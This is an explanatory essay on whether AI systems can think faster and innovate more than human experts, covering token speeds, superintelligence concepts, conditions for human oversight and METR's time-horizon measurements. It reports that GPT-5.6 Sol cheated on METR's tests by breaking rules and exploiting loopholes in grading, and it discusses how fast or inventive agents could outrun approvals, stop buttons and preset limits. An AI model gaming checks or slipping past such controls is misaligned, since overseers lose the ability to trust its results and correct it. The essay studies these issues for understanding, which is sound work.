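# Can AI become faster and more innovative than human experts, and what would its speed mean for human oversight?

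## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or finding a bug in a program. The most capable general systems today are large language models, which learned from enormous amounts of text and write text, including computer code, in response to what people give them. Many researchers expect such systems to overtake human experts in both speed and quality of ideas, and some conclude that people will then be unable to supervise them.

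Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, gave a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that if progress since 2018 is a guide, the world could within four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is doubtful. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, he argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

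The claim has four parts. AI systems may think faster than experts. They may also be more innovative, meaning they produce more work that is both new and valuable. People may find it hard to understand how the systems reach their results. For these reasons, people may be unable to supervise the systems effectively.

The first statement implies little about the rest, as a pocket calculator shows. It multiplies long numbers faster than any accountant, yet it doesn't produce new ideas, engineers understand every circuit in it, and nobody fears losing control of it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for any computing system that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains, and includes both calculators and programs that predict how a protein folds. A modern folding program's learned calculations are much harder to follow than a calculator's, but the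 program returns a shape and stops, so its users lose little control by not understanding it. Innovation also doesn't require speed, since a mathematician may spend seven years on a proof that nobody else could find.

Unlike the first three statements, the fourth is a conclusion. Drawing it from the other three also requires facts about what the system is permitted to do and how people monitor it. Someone can therefore accept that AI will be fast, inventive and hard to understand, and still reject the conclusion.

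### How a language model writes, reasons and acts

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one is split into several. Software turns the text so far into a sequence of tokens, and each token into a list of numbers. The model then performs a long series of multiplications and additions on these numbers, using numerical settings called parameters that were fixed during training. One run of this calculation is called a forward pass.

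A forward pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets nearly all of the probability, whereas several tokens share it after "My favourite colour is". The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text, and starts the next forward pass on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes about 400 passes. In the basic procedure, they run one after another because each pass needs the token from the previous one.

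The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step calculation it can do in one pass. Models get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Asked for 17 times 24, a model may first write that 17 times 20 is 340, then that 17 times 4 is 68, and then give the answer, 408. Each later pass can use the results already written, much as a person doing long division uses the figures on the paper. This reasoning text, which comes before the answer or action, is called the model's chain of thought. Developers now train models to write very long chains of thought for hard problems.

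A chain of thought also gives a human supervisor something to read, but most of the calculation happens inside the forward passes and never appears as text. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even when a model writes out reasoning before it acts, this does not establish that the reasoning explains the computation behind the action.

By itself, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it act in repeated steps towards a goal. ReAct, an early design that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, alternates written reasoning with actions and their results. Sienicki and Sienicki summarize it as a loop of assessing, acting, observing and reassessing. Suppose the goal is to repair a faulty program. The model writes a request to run the program's tests. The controller, which is ordinary software around the model,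 reads the request, runs the tests and adds the error message to the model's input. The model then writes a correction to one file, and the controller saves it and runs the tests again. The loop continues until the tests pass or the run reaches a limit.

The model in this loop can write down an action, but whether it can carry it out depends on the controller and on the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that people have supplied. The same model may be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another, so Sienicki and Sienicki want assessments to cover the whole deployed system, not only the model. They also distinguish permission to act from reliability. A controller may let an agent continue for hours while its errors accumulate, and nothing in the loop itself will halt it.

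### Why many copies can run at once

Training an AI model produces a file of parameters. Anyone with this file, the supporting software and enough suitable hardware can start more copies of the model, even thousands, without repeating the training, whereas each new human expert has to be educated individually.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, lists this lossless replication among the main advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Memory can be copied too, so an operator can stop an agent halfway through a task, copy it with everything it has gathered so far, and have the copies continue the task in different ways. Operators can also pause copies when demand falls and resume them later.

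Genewein and colleagues project a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same hardware. Multiplied together, these come to a little over 11, which they round down to ten. Ten such years would give a factor of ten billion, enough to run more copies than there are people for every copy that runs today. Even without the growth in spending, they project that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall fourfold a year, so a job costing a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand in a decade. These projections give some basis for talk of billions of AI systems, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolations. Growth may slow, and newer models may need so much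 more computation that they cancel out the savings.

It is harder to say what a billion copies could do, because the number of copies is a poor measure of capability. More copies get more total work done in a day, but each copy still goes through its own steps at the same speed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that copies need energy, memory and communication, and may also need local information and permissions that duplication doesn't supply. Copies of one model are also not independent, so a thousand of them may share a single blind spot, whereas human reviewers would make somewhat different mistakes.

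### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The vocabulary for minds beyond the human level comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and he distinguishes three forms, whose definitions Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, reproduce:

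- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence is "composed of a large number of smaller intellects", and its overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

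*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, compares intelligence with baking. One baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The notes treat the collective form, in which many minds work together, as a means to the other two. In their example of its limits, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they discover a clever way to divide the search. More people help when a task can be split into parts, though communication uses up some of the gain. Companies and governments, the nearest thing to collective intellects that exist, tend to move more slowly than the people in them, but a group can hold a variety of knowledge and approaches that one mind lacks.

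The forms are separable in principle. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that an AI with deliberately limited hardware could be no faster than a person and still be superintelligent in quality. But Bostrom holds that each form could eventually produce the others, so they differ only in what they can do directly. A mind of ordinary quality that did a century of research in a year might use the time to design a better mind. Enough speed may therefore lead to innovation, at least in fields where thinking limits progress, which complicates the division between "faster" and "more innovative".

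All three definitions are demanding. A program that drafts a contract in a minute is not a speed superintelligence if it fails at other things any lawyer can do. Genewein and colleagues combine the three forms into a single, more demanding definition. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

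Some critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, object to treating intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through people to machines. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, who quotes him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that later models are more intelligent than earlier ones in the plain sense of the word, and that if this continues they will at some point pass people. That seems enough to answer the objection about quantity, since the claim requires only a rough ordering. But a ranking of models does not show how much a system can discover by thought alone, so Pinker's point about experiment bears directly on how useful speed would be.

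Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor go further and regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review of their work. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

### What human oversight requires

Human oversight means that people observe a system, understand what it does and can change or stop it in time. Having a responsible person present does not guarantee any of this. Sienicki and Sienicki say that effective control requires the reviewer to have usable evidence, enough time to assess it, the authority to step in and a way to change what happens. They argue that without these conditions, approval becomes largely a formality.

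Suppose a bank employee approves payments that an AI agent proposes. She has usable evidence if she sees the invoice and the supplier's history, not just an amount and a green tick. She has time if forty more requests are not waiting. She has real authority if she can refuse without her manager routinely overruling her. She has a means of changing the outcome if her refusal stops the payment, which it will not do if the transfer went out while she was reading. She needs all four, because the first three do not let her stop a payment that has already been made.

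The parts of the claim affect different conditions for oversight. Speed leaves less time. Obscure workings, whatever their cause, reduce the evidence, and so does innovation, because experts can most easily check work that resembles what they already know. Christiano expects this last difficulty to arise soon in AI research itself. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that large parts of the development process will become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review AI. Authority is mostly up to employers and lawmakers, however fast the AI is.

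People can arrange oversight in three ways, and the four conditions apply differently to each. Under approval of each action, often called having a human in the loop, the agent proposes a step and waits for a reviewer to approve it. In principle, the wait gives the reviewer enough time to judge the step, but it also holds the agent to her pace, which loses much of the benefit of its speed. The reviewer is then tempted to approve quickly.

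Under the second arrangement, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. The agent no longer waits for the person, who has to notice trouble, understand it and act before the harm is done. This can work well for a process that goes wrong slowly or whose effects people can undo. A stop button is little help when a deletion or bank transfer takes a fraction of a second.

Or people can set rules beforehand, such as a spending limit, a list of permitted tools or an account that can read a database but not alter it. They can work out the rules at their own pace before the run, and software then enforces them at machine speed. But it is hard to foresee every way an agent could do damage. Read-only access stops it from altering the database, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that it can still do damage if its output sways people or feeds into systems with wider permissions. The problem is worse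 with an inventive agent, which is more likely to find routes that the people who wrote the rules didn't think of.

In practice operators mix the three. Sienicki and Sienicki favour limits on what can happen without further authorisation, with human attention reserved for the decisions that could do most harm. They do not think a person must review every action or understand every internal calculation. This makes the reviewer's task far smaller, provided that a person or program can identify those high-risk decisions in advance.

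## What it means to think faster

One common argument that machines will outpace people is based on the speed of their smallest working parts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a neuron, the brain's signalling cell, peaks at about 200 signals a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor's clock runs at about two billion ticks a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. If thought sped up by the same factor, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

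Neither rate measures the speed of thinking, though. The clock keeps a chip's circuits in step, and a chip needs a great many ticks to do anything useful. A thought likewise takes far longer than one signal from one neuron. Clock rates also explain little of the recent progress in AI. Intel sold a 3 GHz processor in 2002, and most of the chips that run language models today have slower clocks. They get more done because they carry out far more operations at the same time.

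### Erdil's estimate and the replies to it

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil, who studies trends in AI and computing, estimated how long a useful step takes. He added up the delays inside an A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia built for AI work. Fetching a number takes about 30 clock ticks from the memory nearest the circuits and 200 or more from the next level. With other delays included, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation on grids of numbers that makes up most of a forward pass. A multiplication large enough to use most of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

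Erdil then assumed a model with about 100 layers, each containing two multiplications that have to run one after the other:

100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, the chip can generate at most 50 tokens a second for a single sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip can also work on other people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so its total output may be much higher.

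He also compared the hardware with the brain. A common estimate puts the brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's later H100 chip performs, but the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. Erdil concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The hardware comparison is the weaker half of his case. One commenter objected that a chip's rating counts operations the chip performs, while the brain's figure is a guess at how much arithmetic it would take to imitate its cells. A calculation with fewer operations might produce the same thoughts.

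An engineer who worked on AI chips replied that the speed limit comes from sharing hardware, and that physics allows much higher speeds. A machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the network would need only a few clock cycles per layer, and the engineer estimated that it could run about a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion parameters, it would need some 310,000 times as many of these circuits as an H100 has. Erdil answered that signals, limited by the speed of light, would take too long to cross that much silicon. The engineer proposed spreading the circuits over thousands of chips with optical links, but conceded that the same silicon is more profitable when many slower jobs share it. The millionfold speed-up is therefore an estimate for a machine that would be enormously expensive and that nobody has tried to build.

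Other commenters thought 50 tokens a second was already fast. One calculated that it comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes, ignoring quality. Erdil agreed that this is faster, but a hundred times is far less than ten million times, and he thought quality should count. A model with fewer layers produces each token sooner but gives worse answers. If output speed were all that mattered, he wrote, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

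Another commenter responded to the calculator example by proposing to compare two systems' speeds only on tasks that both can do. A calculator is then faster than GPT-4 at sums, but the two can't be compared on drafting contracts. On this basis, the commenter estimated that the language models of 2024 were ten to a hundred times faster than people. Erdil replied that this makes a system fast at a range of tasks, which he would not call thinking faster. The commenter's definition still seems more useful, because someone who wants to know what AI speed will change has to ask about particular kinds of work anyway.

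### What later hardware changed

The 100-microsecond part of Erdil's estimate is out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of Ultrafast, a service that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol on chips from the company Cerebras. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the service generates up to 750 tokens a second, fifteen times the speed in Erdil's estimate.

The gain comes mostly from moving less data. On a GPU, the model's parameters sit in separate memory chips and must be moved to the processor again for every token. Chipmakers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips. Cerebras (2026) makes one chip out of the whole wafer, with 900,000 small processors and 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them, so each parameter is next to the circuits that use it. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so several wafers each hold a few of its layers,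 and only the intermediate results pass between them.

At 750 tokens a second, a token takes 1.33 milliseconds. If the model had 200 multiplications in sequence, as in Erdil's example, each would have to finish in less than 7 microseconds. This is possible by his own figures, which put the smallest multiplication on an A100 at 4.5 microseconds. At that speed, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second but leaves most of the chip idle. The limit of 50 was for running the hardware efficiently.

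GPUs have passed it too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released in September 2026, has an Ultrafast mode that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (Harris, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, 2026). The mode's top speed is 300 tokens a second, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants $500 a month for ChatGPT now* (2026).

Erdil's main objection still holds. The model takes 1.33 milliseconds to add one token to its answer, and in that time a 2 GHz clock completes about 2.7 million cycles.

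### Two measures of human pace

To calculate how many times faster a model is than a person, we need a figure for human speed. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate it at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so they calculate the rate from how many different things a person could have done and how quickly the person chose one.

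Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. A keyboard offers dozens of characters, but English is so predictable that each one carries only about one bit. For example, a reader can easily guess the rest of "the next let". The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Expert typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when the characters are random.

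The fingers don't seem to be the bottleneck. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder memorized the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The rates Zheng and Meister collected run from about 5 bits a second, for memorizing binary digits, to between 30 and 50, for recognizing objects. Ten is therefore a rough middle value, and it is tiny compared with the billion or so bits a second that the senses take in.

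This measure counts the choices that show up in behaviour but leaves out the work the brain does to reach them. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then picks one of about thirty legal moves has produced roughly five bits, however much thinking went into the choice.

In a 2023 forecast of what language models would be like in 2030, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, used 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought so that he could compare it directly with a model's. The figure comes from a study of inner speech, which found that people think in short, abbreviated bursts of words. Counting only those words gives about 380 a minute, while expanding each burst into the full sentence it stands for gives about 4,200. Steinhardt chose the lower number partly because it is close to the rates at which people read and listen.

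He then timed the models of April 2023. His collaborator Lev McKinney had each one count upwards from 1, cut it off after a set number of tokens, and repeated this for lengths from 100 to 1,900 tokens. Fitting a line to the times separates the delay before a model starts from its speed afterwards. GPT-4 generated 370 words a minute, almost exactly the human figure, and the smaller GPT-3.5 generated 1,200. Among the open Pythia models, the smallest, with 70 million parameters, ran almost eighteen times as fast as the largest, with 12 billion. This is the trade-off between quality and speed that Erdil had in mind.

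Steinhardt's median forecast was that a model in 2030 would work at five times human pace. He gave even odds that the true value would fall between half and twenty times human pace. He added that an operator could raise the speed to 125 times human pace by paying more for each piece of work.

### The comparison with 2026 speeds

At 1.33 tokens a word, the ratio Steinhardt used, 750 tokens a second is about 33,800 words a minute, or 89 times the human figure of 380. OpenAI describes Ultrafast as up to 14 times as fast as its standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, a little over 6 times the human figure. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a middle tier that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times standard speed.

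GPT-6 Astra's fastest mode is slower, but its standard mode is similar. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists 45 to 49 tokens a second in *GPT-6 Astra*. The table compares these speeds with both figures for inner speech.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of 380 | Multiple of 4,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 370 | 1 | 0.1 |
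| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 2,400 | 6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | up to 134 | 6,000 | 16 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 33,800 | 89 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–49 | 2,000–2,200 | 5–6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 300 | 13,500 | 36 | 3 |

By Steinhardt's measure, ordinary services reached his forecast for 2030 about four years early, though premium ones are still short of 125 times human speed. But the choice of human figure matters as much as the choice of model. At standard speed, both models run at about half the human pace if the comparison is with full sentences, while Ultrafast is about 280 times faster than Zheng and Meister's typist, who types 120 words a minute. The typist's figure measures how fast people produce text, whereas the inner-speech figures measure how fast they think in words.

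The top speeds also call for some caution. *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (Diario TI, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI published maximum speeds without a method that would show how many requests reach them. Nvidia's claim for Astra, up to eight times standard speed, is also a maximum. Dividing the 300 tokens a second by the standard speed that Artificial Analysis lists gives a speedup of between six and seven times.

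AI models may become much faster still. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen considered a programming task that a model on Cerebras hardware finished in 1.5 seconds. He guessed that the same task might take about 10 milliseconds if engineers combined every available improvement, such as terser reasoning, trimmed-down models and chips with the parameters wired in. Nobody has built such a system, and some of these steps would probably reduce quality. Still, the list suggests that cost and engineering effort limit current speeds more than physics does.

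### Why tokens are not thoughts

A token is not a fixed amount of thinking, though all of these ratios treat it as one. Artificial Analysis ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra at each of its five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. The model used 10.3 million tokens at the lowest setting and 54.3 million at the highest, while its token speed hardly changed. Measured in tokens per second, the settings look about equally fast, even though the model wrote about five times as much at the highest setting to answer the same questions.

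Models also differ in how much they accomplish per token. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on one of the company's tests of professional work while generating 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If that is right, the new model did more with each token, and so became faster in a way that tokens per second does not measure.

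Fewer tokens can also mean less thinking. The software company GitLab compared the original GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own programming benchmark. Astra used 42.7% fewer tokens per run and finished sooner, but it solved 63.3% of the tasks, while Sol solved 76.7%. Whether Astra was the faster thinker depends on what happens after a failed attempt. It probably was faster for routine changes that a programmer will check anyway. If a failure means starting again, the retry uses up some of the time and tokens saved.

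Converting tokens to words adds a smaller error. Steinhardt suspected that 1.33 tokens a word was too low and that the true ratio might be 1.5 or even 2. At 2 tokens a word, Ultrafast's figure falls from 89 to 59. He also noted that a model's words serve a different purpose from inner speech. The model may be writing finished code or an argument with references, which a person would produce far more slowly than 380 words a minute. But models are also wordy, and may need a paragraph to express what a person thinks in a phrase.

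People also do much of their thinking without words. A driver brakes before forming a sentence, and most people recognize a friend's face without describing it to themselves. Word counts don't measure this thinking, or the unwritten calculation inside a model's forward passes. A ratio of 6 or 89 is therefore a fair comparison of the speed of two streams of words, but a poor estimate of how much sooner a model would solve a problem. Estimating that requires timing the whole task, including waits for tools and failed attempts.

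### One fast copy or many slow ones

Erdil's distinction between one sequence and many requests is the difference between serial speed and throughput. Serial speed is how fast one copy gets through steps that each depend on the last. Throughput is the total work that all copies do in a given time. A thousand copies can check a thousand contracts at once, so throughput matters most for that job. Serial speed matters more for tracking down a fault if the result of each test decides what to test next. Extra copies can try other guesses, but they can't run the fifth test without the result of the fourth.

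Operators can trade throughput for speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, hardware that runs k³ copies of a model at normal speed can instead run one copy k² times faster, which cuts throughput by a factor of k. For example, with k = 2, hardware that runs eight copies can instead run one copy at four times the speed. In an hour, that copy does four hours' worth of work instead of the eight that the original copies did together.

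His figure of 125 comes from setting k to 5. The single copy then runs 25 times faster than normal. He expected normal speed to be 5 times human pace, so the copy would run at 125 times human pace. Throughput drops to a fifth, so each piece of work costs five times as much.

The extra speed comes from splitting the matrices. For GPT-3 (2020), Steinhardt's largest multiplication involved a grid of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers. An operator could cut it into 576 tiles and give each to its own GPU, which would finish its small share much sooner. That takes 72 machines of eight GPUs where one would do. He guessed that the model would run only about 30 times faster, because the chips also spend time exchanging results. According to Cerebras, each added chip leaves less arithmetic for every chip to do and makes the exchange slower, until adding hardware slows the model down. Steinhardt thought his rule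 would hold for speed-ups up to at least 100 times, though he noted that newer GPUs leave less room for such gains.

He estimated that the developer of a leading model in 2030 would have enough hardware to run 1.8 million copies of it at five times human pace. Each copy would do a year of work in 2.4 months. By his rule, the same hardware could instead run 14,400 copies at 125 times human pace, and each would do a year of work in three days. Over 2.4 months, the faster copies would complete 360,000 years of work in total, compared with 1.8 million for the slower ones. A developer would accept that loss only for work that is hard to divide among many copies.

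Even then, serial speed shortens only the thinking steps. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process doesn't remove the time taken by the other parts. A commenter on Erdil's post applied this to engine design. Suppose an AI does ten years of design work in a day and proposes a thousand engines. Making them all takes a month, since castings have to cool and machines have to cut metal, and testing them takes another month. If a reliable engine requires ten such rounds, the project takes about twenty months, compared with the commenter's estimate of a hundred years for people. The project is therefore about 60 times faster, even though the thinking is more than 3,000 times faster.

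A second commenter replied that a fast thinker would avoid slow experiments by writing much better simulations and choosing designs that are easy to simulate. The first doubted that existing data are good enough for such simulations, particularly in biology. Neither could settle the question, because the answer depends on how much one can learn from a few well-chosen experiments. Pinker's objection depends on the same thing. Mathematics and much of programming rarely require slow experiments, so high serial speed should be worth nearly its full value there.

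### Whether speed can replace quality

The comparison so far has assumed that the fast system can do the work. In his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, his term for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge questioned whether speed could make up for a lack of ability. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight, expecting them to answer no. He used the example to distinguish a human-quality mind that only runs faster from one that thinks better.

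The example is a problem for anyone who expects a system weaker than an expert to catch up by being faster. It doesn't affect Bostrom's idea of speed superintelligence, which starts from a human intellect.

One reply is that a weaker thinker can search further if it has enough time, and chess gives some support for this. Erdil recalled that around 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, while programs on ordinary computers were clearly weaker. He argued that those ordinary programs would also have played at the top level if they had been given far more time per move than a human player gets. In principle, a program that tries every line of play to the end would play perfectly. Another commenter argued more generally that faster hardware can reach the same result in the same time with a worse method, if the method is worse only because it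 takes more steps.

But search time grows very quickly with depth. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that tries them all needs about 35 times as long to look one move further ahead. Making the program a million times faster lets it look a little under four moves further in the same time. Skipping lines that cannot affect its choice roughly doubles that gain, which is still small for a millionfold speedup.

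A commenter who knew the history of computer chess added that people used extra time better than the early programs did. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, human experts followed the few promising lines very deep, while the programs spread their effort over every line. The programs did best in fast games, where people had no time to plan. On that account, more time for both sides would have helped the better thinker more.

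Search also needs a way to produce candidates that include a good one, and a way to recognize it. A chess program has both, because the rules determine every legal move and define checkmate. The dog has neither for geometry. It will never write down a proof, so even after a thousand years it would have nothing to select from. Language models can write any proof or program that fits in their output, and where software can check the result, they can keep trying until something passes. In fields where nobody can quickly tell whether an idea is any good, faster guessing mostly produces more ideas that nobody has judged.

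Extra thinking raises GPT-6 Astra's test scores less at its higher effort settings. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of coding, science and office work, going from the lowest setting to the next adds 7.9 million tokens and raises the score from 43 to 52. Going from the middle setting to the highest adds 28.7 million tokens, which more than doubles the reasoning, but raises the score only from 55 to 57. Points on the index are not equal steps in ability, and the last few may be harder to gain. Still, a faster chip that made the highest setting as quick as the middle one would improve the answers only slightly.

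Speed makes up for quality best in contests where reacting first is enough to win. Branwen gives the example of a robot hand that wins every game of rock-paper-scissors. A high-speed camera detects which shape the human hand is forming, and the robot forms the one that beats it before the person can notice. The robot needs almost no intelligence, yet it would beat a cleverer opponent who moved at human speed.

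## How capability and working time are measured against experts

A model's token speed does not show whether it can do a given job or how long the job would take from start to finish. Researchers measure these separately, but readers often confuse the results because the best-known measure of capability is expressed in hours.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group, tests the abilities of AI models. METR's time horizon measure is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. In one, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In another, it must make a trading-simulation program run 30 times faster, which takes a person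 eight hours.

METR first timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would distort an ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

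AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every run as a success or failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark at the level people had reached.

Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each model, relating its chance of success *p* to the length of the task *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is an S-shaped (logistic) curve over the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. The fit uses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's runs. The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

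Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours by METR's estimate, and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Suppose the 16 hours are exact. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, so (16/3.1)^β has to equal 4, which makes *β* about 0.845. For an eight-hour task the curve then gives:

p = 1 / (1 + (8/16)^0.845) ≈ 1 / 1.56 ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives a 32% success rate for a 40-hour task. It gives 99% only for tasks of about four minutes, though this extrapolates the curve well beyond what the data support. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Still, a model with a 16-hour horizon is clearly far from reliable on 16-hour tasks.

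Some eight-hour tasks may also have a higher or lower chance of success than 64%. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

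Time horizons are measured in human working time. A 16-hour horizon describes tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the model may finish one in far less time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't give exact times, which vary with the company hosting the model and the software around it.

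The difference between difficulty and working time is largest when a model has to answer without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon under this restriction at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The model goes straight to its answer on problems that would take a person perhaps half an hour. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was a horizon of seven minutes by 2028. Their new estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly all of their test problems right.

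### Why the latest horizons are uncertain

METR's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

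The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to place it on the scale, and the suite had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

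As models complete more of the suite, small choices in the analysis also affect the results more. In March 2026, METR corrected one mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable, so the figure for Mythos is best read as a lower bound.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem, because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. On that basis, Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, about the same as Opus 4.6's. Counting those runs as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure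 it*.

Leaving the runs out gave 71 hours, but this discarded the data for several of the longest tasks, and R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR would not endorse any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. The strict count is the most useful for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, since a user who wants working software gains nothing from a trick that fools the marking program. It may still understate what Sol could do if it stopped cheating.

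METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this version and states that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

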